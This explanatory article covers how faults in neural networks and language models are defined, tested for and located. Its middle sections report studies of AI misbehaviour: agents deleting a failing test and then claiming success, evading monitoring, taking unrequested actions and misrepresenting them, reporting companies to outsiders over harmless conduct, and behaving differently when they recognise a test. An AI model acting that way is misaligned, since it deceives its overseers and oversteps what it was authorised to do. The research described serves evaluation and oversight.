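# Finding, repairing and ruling out faults in large neural networks, specialised and general

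## What a fault is in a model that was trained and not written

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers that a training procedure fitted to examples, and only in small part from instructions that a person wrote. Such programs translate text, recommend videos, predict the shapes of proteins and answer questions in chatbots. Sometimes they give wrong answers or do something nobody wanted. Debugging a network means finding the cause and fixing it. Verifying a network means showing, by proof or thorough testing, that it does what it should. Programmers have debugged and verified ordinary software for decades, but most of their methods depend on features that a trained network lacks.

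A failure is a wrong or unwanted output or action of the model. A fault is whatever causes the failure, and it may be far from where the failure appears.

### Neurons, weights and training

The basic unit of a network, the neuron, takes in a list of numbers and gives out one. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, often one that turns negative sums into zero:

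a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation on that input. The list of numbers that a larger part of the network produces is also called an activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the layer before it as input. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that recognises images, in which the first layers might detect edges and simple shapes and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. Activations change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. The weights and constants together are the model's parameters, and their number is the usual measure of its size. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) uses open models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA that have between 20.9 and 36 billion parameters.

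Training sets the weights by gradient descent. In a network with one neuron and one weight, w = 0.5, and without the constant or the fixed function, the input 2 gives the output 1. The right answer in the training example is 3. A formula called the loss measures the error; if it squares the difference, the loss is 4. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to the weight, here −8, which means that raising w lowers the error. The training program moves w a small step against the slope. With a step size of 0.1, w becomes 1.3, the output 2.6 and the loss 0.16. A real training run adjusts billions of weights at once and repeats this over many batches of examples. People choose the data, the step size and the loss, but nobody decides what any particular weight is for.

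Most current language models are transformers, a design that works on tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads from that list and adds the result of its computation back in. Attention layers bring in information from other tokens, and layers of ordinary neurons transform what is there. After the last layer, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Developers first train a model to predict huge amounts of text (pretraining), then continue training on smaller datasets (fine-tuning). Many add reinforcement learning, in which training makes answers that earn a high automatic score more likely.

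### How a programmer debugs, and what is missing here

Suppose an online shop's program charges tax twice, although its specification is to charge it once. A test reveals the failure because an order of £100 at 20% tax should come to £120, but the program returns £144. The programmer steps through the code, finds the responsible line, deletes it, and reruns all the old tests to check that nothing else broke.

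A fault in a trained network is hard to define because the wanted behaviour is hard to specify. Sculley, Holt and colleagues pointed out in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that engineers turn to machine learning in exactly those cases where they cannot write the wanted behaviour as program logic. With open-ended text, there may also be many right answers. Shbita, Gentile and colleagues had no standard test to use when they set out to debug how IBM's and other models drew diagrams from descriptions, in *A Systematic Approach for Large Language Models Debugging* (2026), so they had to decide what a good diagram was before they could count failures.

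Failing tests are also hard to interpret. The shop returns £144 every time, but a language model usually picks its tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same question can fail once and pass on the next try. The test may also be wrong. On one question-answering task, Shbita and colleagues found that several models failed on the same questions, and traced the problem to unreliable reference answers and automatic judges. After they repaired the evaluation, one IBM model's correctness score rose from 0.74 to 0.90.

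The search for the line responsible for a fault is harder in a network than in ordinary software. A network's owner can print every weight and activation, but the printout doesn't show what each number does. In *An empirical study of fault localisation techniques for deep neural networks*, Humbatova, Kim and colleagues (2025) explain that ordinary software carries its decision logic in its source code, while a network's depends on its structure, its training settings, its data and the framework that trained it. They also found that quite different changes can repair the same network equally well, so there may be no single responsible place, even in principle.

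A trained model is also hard to patch, because no weight means "apply tax". Engineers can retrain or fine-tune the model, change selected weights, or add a written instruction to its input, but each of these methods changes its behaviour indirectly.

Finally, tests that an older version passed give less assurance about the new version than they do in ordinary code. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for questions that an older model answered correctly and its successor got wrong. One concerned a teacher with five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, each with 15 students paying $15. Qwen2.5 gave the right total, $7,425. Qwen3 gave $2,925, which is the total for 13 classes instead of 33, as if the weekday classes met only once a week. Across five pairs of models, the older versions had solved between 43 and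 125 problems of a small programming test, and the newer ones failed on 10 to 17 of those. These models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and answered without an extended reasoning phase, so the rate may well be lower for frontier models. Still, a higher average score clearly does not mean that everything that worked before still works.

### Where a fault can sit

Training data is the most obvious place for a fault. Anthropic described one case in the 2025 system card for its Claude 4 models, a document on testing published with the release. An early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes referred to Jones Foods, a fictional poultry company, as though the model had a duty to protect the company's interests. The model's pretraining data included about 150,000 published transcripts from an Anthropic experiment about that company, without the instructions that explained the fictional setting. Extra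 training on corrected answers mostly removed this behaviour.

A fault can also come from something the training data lacks. An IBM model that fills gaps in program code kept getting the indentation wrong. Shbita and colleagues found that the training examples had been cut at logical boundaries in the code, so the missing middle pieces rarely contained any indentation to learn from. When they cut the code at random points instead and retrained from the base model, success on single-line gaps rose from 0.15 to 0.72.

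Training settings include the rewards in reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one that had an unintended effect. ChatGPT had begun to put goblins and gremlins into its metaphors. Users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of those that mentioned goblins. The reward meant to encourage that personality gave higher scores to answers with such creatures in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked. As the habit grew in Nerdy answers, it grew by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality, and model-written answers containing it ended up in later training data. OpenAI had already begun training its next model, GPT-5.5, when it found the cause, and it patched that model's coding tool with an instruction asking for fewer goblins.

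A fault can sit in the learned weights even when nobody has made an identifiable mistake. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) studied a small model that had to close a list in Python code with one bracket, or with two if the list was nested inside another. They traced the circuit, meaning the connected parts of the model that do this task. One part responds to opening brackets, an attention layer averages that response over all the text so far, and a later layer checks whether the average is high enough for two brackets. This works on short lists, but in a long list the extra tokens dilute the average and the model closes a nested list with a single bracket. The model had learned a shortcut that fitted the ordinary examples. Gao and colleagues found that conventional models of similar ability also fail on long lists.

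The last place a fault can be is the software that serves the model to its users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers three bugs that degraded answers in August and September 2025, though the models themselves had not changed. One sent requests to wrongly configured servers and affected 16% of the traffic to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious syntax errors into code. The company's tests missed the drop in quality, partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake.

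To a user, the IBM model's bad indentation, the unclosed bracket and the corrupted output would all look like code that does not run, but their repairs have almost nothing in common. Faults in the surrounding software are more familiar. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (2025) reviewed 308 bugs in programs for training and running large models. It found that symptoms were often far from their causes, yet 48% of the bugs needed only minimal code changes.

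Public bug records probably make this kind of fault look more common than it is, because people seem to post more about code that crashes than about a network that trains without raising an error but performs badly. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) sorts faults into 92 types, drawing on 1,059 forum posts, bug reports and code changes, and on interviews with 20 researchers and developers. Twenty-seven of the types came only from the interviews.

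### Why these faults are hard to pin down

A model's behaviour is spread over many weights. To measure this, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models, in which most weights are forced to zero, and compared them with conventional ones. They cut each model down to the smallest set of parts that could still do a given simple task, and the sets from the conventional models were roughly 16 times larger. Training every model to be sparse would make inspection easier, but it takes 100 to 1,000 times more computing for the same ability.

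Retraining also gives a different network each time. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times with the same configuration, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the added weights and the order of the examples. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They had already spent weeks building five new training sets to fix differences smaller than the gap between these scores. They calculated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 runs of each version.

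Other evidence suggests that training runs vary less. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs of small language models, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and found the course of training highly consistent apart from some outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models become more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never do. The Greek result fits this better than it first appears, since two of the three runs nearly coincide and all three reasoned in Greek as intended. Training seems to produce similar results most of the time and a different result occasionally. Even occasional differences are a problem for an engineer who retrains once to check a repair, because the failure may have disappeared,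 or a new one appeared, by chance.

Sculley and colleagues named the oldest obstacle "Changing Anything Changes Everything" when describing the prediction systems of 2015. Training fits all the weights together, so if the typical values of one input change, the best weights for every other input may also change. Changing the settings, the selection of data or "essentially every other possible tweak" can have the same effect.

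Changes to today's models can also cause unexpected harm, even when the weights stay the same. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to its coding tool's standing instructions to limit the length of replies. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that weeks of testing had shown no harm. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop for two models, and the company removed the line four days after it had shipped. A change does not always do such harm, but only broad testing can show whether it has. When Shbita and colleagues fine-tuned an IBM model to write database queries, they found no loss on general tasks.

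### Specialised and general-purpose

Whether all this gets worse when one model serves many purposes depends on what "general" means. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (*A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, 2025) call a system general if outside users can ask it to perform a large number of tasks, and specialised if it offers them a small number of well-specified services. They acknowledge that this definition is not fully rigorous, because the number of tasks depends on how finely one divides them. A language model that translates messages on a social network could be described as doing "social media", "translation" or "next-token prediction". The last label would make nearly every chatbot specialised, so it is more useful to count what users can ask for.

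Bengio and colleagues distinguish general-purpose from specialised models differently. They class AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because others can adapt such models to further tasks, such as designing small proteins. If models are classed by what they offer users, AlphaFold 3 is specialised, because it offers a handful of well-described predictions.

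The breadth of a model's task does not indicate its size. El-Mhamdi and colleagues concede that a system that only recommends content may have trillions of parameters and be extremely complex internally. Such a system would be many times larger than the general-purpose models of 20 to 36 billion parameters that Kirouane and Petrocheilos tuned, and there is no reason to expect its weights to be easier to read.

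The breadth of a model's training data can vary separately from its task and size, as IBM's work on database queries illustrates. The model began at about 20% accuracy. Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples of the task raised this to 50%, while mixing the same examples into about a million examples of general text, mathematics and code raised it to 60%. The task was equally narrow and the model equally large in both cases. A small single-purpose network and a large chatbot differ in task, data and size, so if engineers find one easier to debug, that does not by itself show that generality is the reason.

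## Detecting failures by testing

An engineer can start looking for a fault only after someone has noticed a failure. Developers try to find failures before release by running the model on inputs for which they know or can judge what a good output looks like. They often report the result as a single number, such as the share of correct answers on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).

A system can score well on that number and still fail often on some kinds of input. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but was wrong about 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. The average also depends on which faces are in the test. If the test had included only light-skinned faces, accuracy would have been much higher with no change to the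 system. Averages over different tasks are even harder to interpret. BIG-bench, a benchmark of more than 200 tasks for language models, gives a task about sports as much weight as one about cause and effect.

The remedy is to record the input, output and score for every test item. Anyone can then sort the results by a property that nobody thought would matter when the test was written. One breast-cancer screening system outperformed six radiologists overall, but a breakdown of its errors showed that it had missed some cancers that all six had found. Sheng and Lu needed both models' answers to each question to find the questions that only the newer model got wrong. Developers and researchers rarely publish such records. Burnell and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results.

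### Changing what should not matter

Many inputs have no known correct answer. A tester can still detect failures by changing an input in a way that should not affect the output, then running the model on both versions. If the outputs disagree, at least one is wrong, and the tester does not need to know which.

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that a self-driving network from Nvidia correctly steered left when given an image of a bend in the road, but steered right, into the guardrail, when given a slightly darker version of the same image. Language models can be sensitive to equally trivial changes. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) cites earlier research in which the formatting of a prompt drastically changed accuracy on a wide range of tasks.

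A related method gives the same input to several models built for the same job. If one driving network turns left and the others turn right, one of them has probably failed. Both methods miss consistent errors. A model passes if it makes the same mistake on the light and dark images, and several models pass if they share a mistake. Someone also has to think of the change to try.

### Counting the neurons that a test activates

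Programmers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing, because a bug in a line that never runs will go unnoticed. The measure is nearly useless for a network, which runs the same few lines of code on every input. Pei and colleagues found that for most of the systems they tested, one random input ran all the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. They proposed counting neurons instead:

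coverage = (neurons whose activation exceeds t on at least one test input) / (all neurons)

The tester chooses the threshold t. If a set of test images pushes 600 of a network's 1,000 neurons above it, coverage is 60%.

DeepXplore, a testing program, starts from ordinary inputs and alters them step by step to activate more neurons and make similar networks give different outputs. It uses the same calculus as training, but adjusts the input instead of the weights. On 15 networks for tasks such as recognising images, steering cars and spotting malicious software, it took about a second on a laptop to find an input that caused a failure.

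Later studies cast doubt on whether coverage had contributed to that success. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the success more likely came from the search for errors itself. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested this on eight networks. They used adversarial attacks, which make small deliberate changes to an input until the network errs, and added a term that rewarded higher coverage. Across 2,095 sets of test images, they examined 64 correlations between coverage and the attacks' success. Only 2 were strongly positive, and 33 were negative. Test sets with higher coverage also tended to contain less natural images. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) likewise concluded that coverage is a poor indicator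 of fault detection.

Results are similar for language models. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) found that inputs that cause errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with random noise. Coverage seems to depend on how novel an input is rather than on whether the model gets it wrong. It did track the variety of a test set in most of the 33 configurations they tried, so it may still help a tester notice when many tests are much alike.

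More refined measures also have problems. One leading measure replaces the yes-or-no count with the spread of each layer's activations. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that this score can fall when a tester adds tests. If a neuron produces +10 and −10 on two tests, the variance is 100. Adding two tests that produce +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the first two tests are as useful as before. The measure's inventors proposed ignoring any test that does not raise the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests, by up to 10.42% in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

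The analogy with code probably fails because a neuron takes part in many behaviours. A test that activates the neuron once covers only one of a vast number of combinations of neurons, and the failure may occur in another.

### Grouping the errors

A tester who has found a thousand failures needs to know what they have in common. One way to find out is to look for slices, which are groups of inputs on which the model does unusually badly. Early methods sorted the inputs by labels already in the data, so they could only find groups that someone had thought to label. Later methods turn each input into a list of numbers, with similar inputs getting similar lists, and search for clusters that contain many failures.

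BehaviorBox, the method of Tjuatja and Neubig, applies this idea to the differences between two language models. It works in four steps:

1. A separate language model turns each word, in its context, into 768 numbers. The program adds two more, the probabilities that the compared models gave to that word.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each list from a few simple features, finds 3,000 such features.
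3. For each feature, the program collects up to 50 words that activate it most strongly. It keeps the feature only if the two models' probabilities for those words differ clearly.
4. Another language model describes what the words have in common, then checks its description in a second round. The researchers correct or discard the labels that are still wrong.

The method showed, for example, that the larger models were better at predicting archaic spelling and dialect. It also revealed differences between models with almost identical average scores.

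A description such as "archaic spelling" is a hypothesis that the tester still has to check on new examples, because some groups will look bad by chance. A tester who compares 3,000 groups at the usual 5% significance level should expect about 150 false alarms even if the model is equally good on all of them.

### Models that probe other models

Some failures appear only in long conversations, or when a model works as an agent, using tools to carry out a task over many steps. Writing tests for these failures by hand is slow. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source program that uses one language model to test another.

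A researcher writes a seed instruction, which briefly describes what to investigate, such as whether a model will resort to blackmail to preserve its goals. An auditor model plans a scenario and writes the target model's standing instructions. It then plays the user and invents tools and their results. If a line of questioning leads nowhere, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. A judge model scores each transcript for traits such as deception and flattery, and the researcher reads the most worrying transcripts.

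The first trial covered 14 models and 111 seed instructions. In several scenarios, models working inside fictional companies found evidence of wrongdoing and tried to report it to outsiders on their own initiative. The researchers then changed one element of the scenario at a time. Some models still tried to report the company when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy.

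Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the set to 181 seeds. Running each seed with two auditors gave 362 transcripts per model. Grok 4 repeatedly took actions nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when questioned. A companion program, Bloom, tests one chosen behaviour in more depth. Anthropic built these tools partly because fixed tests go out of date, for example when they end up in the training data of later models. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep it independent of any AI company.

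Petri's scores are useful for comparing models, but they are not failure rates. A score depends on how many of the seeds create an opportunity for the failure being measured, and Anthropic calls that number largely arbitrary.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a model passes every test. If it fails on a share p of all uses, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

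(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 tests and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. A model used ten million times a day could still fail about 10,000 of those times. The true rate may be far lower, but these tests cannot show that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about 30 million tests without a failure. No number of tests would bring the bound to zero, although a proof could.

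The number of tests therefore matters most when the result looks perfect. OpenAI built an evaluation with difficult or impossible tasks to see whether a model would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in production, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. That is a large improvement, but zero failures in 30 tests would allow a true failure rate of almost 10%, while zero in 3,000 would allow only 0.1%. Developers do not always publish the number of tests. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that Astra's system card left out the number of items in a different test, on made-up facts. A later addition to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

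The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, which 3,000 rewordings of three scenarios are not. Above all, it assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. If 5% of requests are in a language the tests left out, the model could pass all 3,000 tests and still fail on every one of those requests, which is 500,000 failures a day at ten million daily uses. Drawing a fair sample is especially hard for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list everything users will ask.

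Counting failures in real use avoids most of this problem. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained a severe case of overstating success, and about 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring. In one session, the agent failed to convert one of a set of tests, deleted it, and then announced that it had converted the set. The drawback of this method is that users encounter these failures before anyone counts them.

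### When a model can tell that it is being tested

A test can also differ from real use because the model treats it as a test. Nolan (2025), in *'I think you're testing me'*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did so. In one exchange its output included the line "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had listed models' growing ability to tell tests from deployment among the reasons pre-release safety testing had become harder.

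A model's text does not always reveal whether it suspects a test, so Anthropic also examines its activations. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the activations showed the model considering that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural suite. Anthropic later used a stricter measure, counting a transcript only if treating the situation as a test shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the results as 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that the system card for Mythos 5.2 hardly estimates how much these choices changed, or in which direction.

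Evidence is mixed on how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding one line identifying the task as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The drop for Fable 5.2 is large, though this was a quick experiment on one artificial task. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's activations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour.

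Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction, with all six models doing worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured raised its success rate substantially, and giving it a false purpose for the test lowered the rate. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* describes a similar finding from Google DeepMind, in which Gemini took more unethical actions when it treated a scenario as a puzzle to solve. The line peralice added may fit this pattern too, since it mentioned both the test and what the test measured.

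A tester therefore cannot correct for the problem by assuming that models behave a little worse in real use. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests, but in 43% of them its choices depended on treating the situation as a test. Discarding those leaves 1,710 tests, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.18%. Even this figure is probably too low. Extreme scenarios are among the easiest to identify as tests, so the discarded tests would include many of those meant to reveal the most serious failures.

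Developers are trying to make the tests more realistic. In Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a classifier that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. Together these changes cut signs of test awareness by a median of 47.3% on Claude models. They also hid the opportunities for misbehaviour among so much ordinary material that some models never noticed them, and a model that misses the opportunity can pass the test without facing the intended choice. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real code, tools and standing instructions. This raised their measure of how closely the tests resemble real use from 4.6% to 32.8%, while the rate of cheating did not change significantly.

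## Ranking suspicious neurons, layers and training settings

Testing a model produces a list of inputs on which it fails and, usually, a longer list on which it works. Programmers have long used such lists to find faults in ordinary code, by ranking its lines from most to least suspicious and reading the top few first. Software engineers have adapted this idea to neural networks, mostly small and medium ones. Some tools rank neurons. Others rank layers or training settings, such as the learning rate (the step size in gradient descent), mostly to find mistakes in the program that trained the network.

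### Comparing failing and passing inputs

In ordinary code, a line that runs in most failing tests and few passing ones is a good suspect. For a network, testers look at neurons instead and, as in neuron coverage, count a neuron as active if its activation exceeds a threshold. The Ochiai formula then gives each neuron a score:

suspiciousness = F / √(T × (F + P))

F and P are the numbers of failing and passing inputs on which the neuron is active, and T is the total number of failing inputs. A neuron that is active on every failing input and no passing input scores 1.

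Suppose a network fails on 10 of 100 test images. One neuron is active on 8 of the failing images and 5 of the 90 passing ones, so it scores 8/√(10 × 13) = 0.70. A second neuron is active on 9 failing and 80 passing images, so it scores 9/√(10 × 89) = 0.30. The second scores lower, despite being active on more of the failures, because it is active on almost all the images and so hardly separates failures from successes.

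The choice of formula can change the ranking. Tarantula, another formula, compares the share of failing inputs that activate a neuron with the share of passing inputs that do. It gives these two neurons 0.94 and 0.50, the same order as Ochiai. But a neuron activated by just one image, a failing one, gets the maximum score of 1 from Tarantula and 0.32 from Ochiai. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) found that the two formulas pick out different neurons, particularly in convolutional networks, a common design for images.

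*DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) applied three such formulas to six networks. Three classified handwritten digits and had 19,000 to 27,000 parameters. The other three classified small photographs and had 400,000 to 1.25 million parameters. After ranking the neurons, DeepFault slightly changes the pixels of correctly classified images to raise the activations of the most suspicious neurons. If those neurons contribute to failures, the network should misclassify the altered images.

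Choosing neurons by formula often lowered accuracy more than choosing them at random. On one digit network, accuracy on the altered images was 20% with ten neurons chosen by Ochiai, 23% with ten chosen by Tarantula and 75% with ten chosen at random. On the photographs, a third formula, D*, did no better than random choice, although it had worked well on the digits.

This shows that raising the chosen neurons' activations can cause errors, but not that the neurons are faulty. In the digit networks, most of them were in the later layers, where neurons have more influence on the answer whether or not they are faulty. The experiment did not test whether correcting their weights removed the original failures, which would have been more direct evidence. The score measures only correlation, so if a network does badly on blurred images, a neuron that responds to blur will score high even if it detects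 blur perfectly.

### Altering the network to see what changes

One way to get beyond correlation is to change a part of the network and see what happens. Ghanbari, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *Mutation-based Fault Localization of Deep Neural Networks*, built a tool called deepmufl that does this to a finished network without retraining it. The tool makes many copies of the network, each with one small alteration, and runs every copy on the passing and failing inputs. It has 79 kinds of alteration, such as halving a neuron's weights, replacing its fixed function or deleting a layer. The assumption is that altering a sound part will mostly spoil right answers, while altering a faulty part will mostly change wrong ones. In the tool's default version, each alteration gets a score:

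score = (failing inputs whose result changes) / (all inputs whose result changes)

A layer's suspiciousness is the highest score among its alterations.

Their worked example is a network with two layers of two neurons. It predicts from three side lengths whether a mould will produce a proper triangle, and is right on two of six test inputs. Every alteration to the first layer changes only those two right answers, so that layer scores 0. In the second layer, halving one neuron's weights changes two wrong answers and one right one, for a score of 0.67. Replacing that layer's fixed function with softmax, which turns the outputs into probabilities, changes three wrong answers and no right ones, for a score of 1. The second layer therefore ranks first, and its top-scoring alteration also suggests the repair. Retraining with softmax raises accuracy from 33% to 67%.

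Ghanbari and colleagues then collected 109 faulty programs from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask for help. The best version of deepmufl, which counts only changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, ranked the faulty layer first in 53 of them. Four older tools found between 21 and 30 faults each, and all four missed 21 of the 53 that deepmufl found. In one of those 21 programs, the network had to predict values that could be negative, but its last layer turned every negative number into zero. The network's error fell normally during training, so tools that look for abnormal training missed the fault.

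Some of these networks had only two layers, so a random guess would be right half the time, which makes the result somewhat less impressive. Eighty of the 109 faults were also wrong fixed functions, for which deepmufl can try replacements directly. Because it examines only the finished network, it cannot detect a bad learning rate or bad training data. It took about 17 minutes per network on average, though Ghanbari and colleagues found that testing a random half of the alterations took about half as long and still located 49 faults.

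### Watching the training run

Some faults leave traces while the network is still learning. Wardat, Le and Rajan (2021), in *DeepLocalize*, wrote a tool that records values after each batch of training examples, including the outputs of every layer, the weights, the latest changes to the weights, and the loss. It stops training and reports a fault if it finds one of these signs:

- a value that is infinite or undefined
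- a layer whose average output is zero in at least a quarter of the iterations
- an average that has not changed for 50 iterations
- a loss that has stopped falling while accuracy has stopped rising

The report shows the layer and whether the problem appeared while the network was computing its answer or while the training program was updating the weights.

Wardat and colleagues tried this on 40 faulty programs from Stack Overflow and GitHub. DeepLocalize detected a problem in 34 of them and correctly located it in 21. The checks built into Keras, the software library these programs used, detected problems in 32 but could not locate any. The gain was therefore almost entirely in location, though DeepLocalize gave a wrong location or none for nearly half the programs. In one program, the learning rate was 0.1 when it should have been 0.001, and DeepLocalize pointed to the second layer. The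 learning rate does not belong to any layer, but its effects became visible there first because each step of training feeds into the next.

DeepDiagnosis later extended DeepLocalize's rules to cover more warning signs and added suggested repairs. *An Effective Data-Driven Approach for Localizing Deep Learning Faults* (2023) replaced the rules with a network trained to recognise faults from the values recorded during training, and it outperformed DeepLocalize.

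Of the tools described so far, only DeepFault looks for faults in the learned weights. Deepmufl and DeepLocalize look for mistakes in the training program, such as a missing layer or an unsuitable loss, which a programmer can correct before retraining the model. The language model that closed a nested list with one bracket had no such mistake in its training program, and its training would probably have looked normal throughout. Causal methods for transformers are better suited to faults of that kind.

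### An independent comparison

Most of these tools had been tested only by their own developers, on faults the developers had collected. Humbatova and colleagues therefore compared four of them on the same 33 faulty programs. Seventeen had faults planted in networks that had worked well at tasks such as recognising digits, sorting news articles and steering a simulated car. The other 16 had real faults.

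Real faults were hard to obtain. Only 9 of the 58 that one tool's developers had used were reliably reproducible. An earlier review had examined 490 faults from five collections, including the one used for DeepLocalize. It rejected 176 as invalid, often because the code or the original report was missing, and found 18 that were both realistic and reproducible. The scores that developers reported for their own tools are based partly on collections like these.

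The four tools work differently:

- DeepDiagnosis monitors training, as described above.
- UMLAUT combines monitoring with checks of the program's settings.
- Neuralint applies 23 rules to the code without running it.
- DeepFD trains 20 copies of the network and takes 160 measurements from the training runs. It passes these to classifiers that have learned, from programs with planted faults, to recognise five kinds of fault.

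Humbatova and colleagues scored each tool on recall (the share of the true faults it named) and precision (the share of the faults it named that were true). DeepFD had a recall of 0.33 and the other tools 0.19 or less, measured against the one recorded repair for each program. Neuralint's developers had reported that it detected 71% of faults in their own test.

The tools fell short partly because none of them can detect certain faults, such as a wrong batch size. Some of the advice was also wrong. UMLAUT recommended softmax for the last layer in 31 of the 33 programs, and in 61% of those cases the layer already had it. Humbatova and colleagues removed these suggestions before scoring, so UMLAUT's reported precision is higher than a user would find. DeepFD's lead is fragile because the tool can report a wrong fixed function without naming the layer. Leaving out the five programs where this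 matters lowers its recall from 0.33 to 0.20.

### Why a fault can have several correct locations

Some of the apparent errors were correct answers that the recorded repairs did not include. To find other valid repairs, Humbatova and colleagues started from each faulty program and changed one setting at a time, for example multiplying the learning rate by ten, doubling the number of neurons in a layer or deleting a layer. They trained every variant ten times and averaged the results. They continued the search from the five best variants at each stage, for up to 48 hours. Any variant that did at least as well as the recorded repair counted as another correct answer.

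They found an average of 53 alternatives for each planted fault and 20 for each real one, although 11 of the 33 programs had none that the search could find. The alternatives for real faults differed from the recorded repair in almost five settings on average. Accepting them changed the scores considerably:

| Tool | Recall, one accepted repair | Recall, several accepted repairs | Precision, several accepted repairs | Average time |
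|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 283 s |
| Neuralint | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 7 s |
| UMLAUT | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 100 s |
| DeepDiagnosis | below 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 35 s |

The second recall column is generous because it compares the tool's answer with whichever accepted repair matches it best, and one program had 291 alternatives. A tool that named settings at random would also score higher this way. Even on this measure, the best tool missed nearly half of the faults.

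The same fault can be located equally correctly in the learning rate, the loss function or the preparation of the data, as a small calculation shows. The earlier network has a single weight of 0.5, an input of 2 and a right answer of 3. Training works with a learning rate of 0.1, but with a learning rate of 1 the first update moves the weight to 8.5, the output jumps to 17, and every further update makes the error larger. The obvious repair is to lower the learning rate to 0.1. Dividing the loss by ten has exactly the same effect on the weight, because the slope becomes ten times smaller. Rescaling the input from 2 to 0.5 also works, and the error then halves with each update.

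The same is true of learned weights. Suppose a neuron's fixed function turns negative sums into zero and passes positive ones on unchanged, and its effect on the next layer is twice as strong as it should be. Halving its outgoing weights corrects this, and so does halving its incoming weights and its constant, which belong to a different layer. Both repairs give identical outputs on every input, so no test of the outputs can show which weights were at fault.

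An engineer who only needs a working network can make the repair at any of these locations. The practical way to judge a tool's answer is to make the repair it suggests and retrain, preferably several times. This is a much better test than comparing the answer with what another programmer happened to change.

### Asking a language model for the diagnosis

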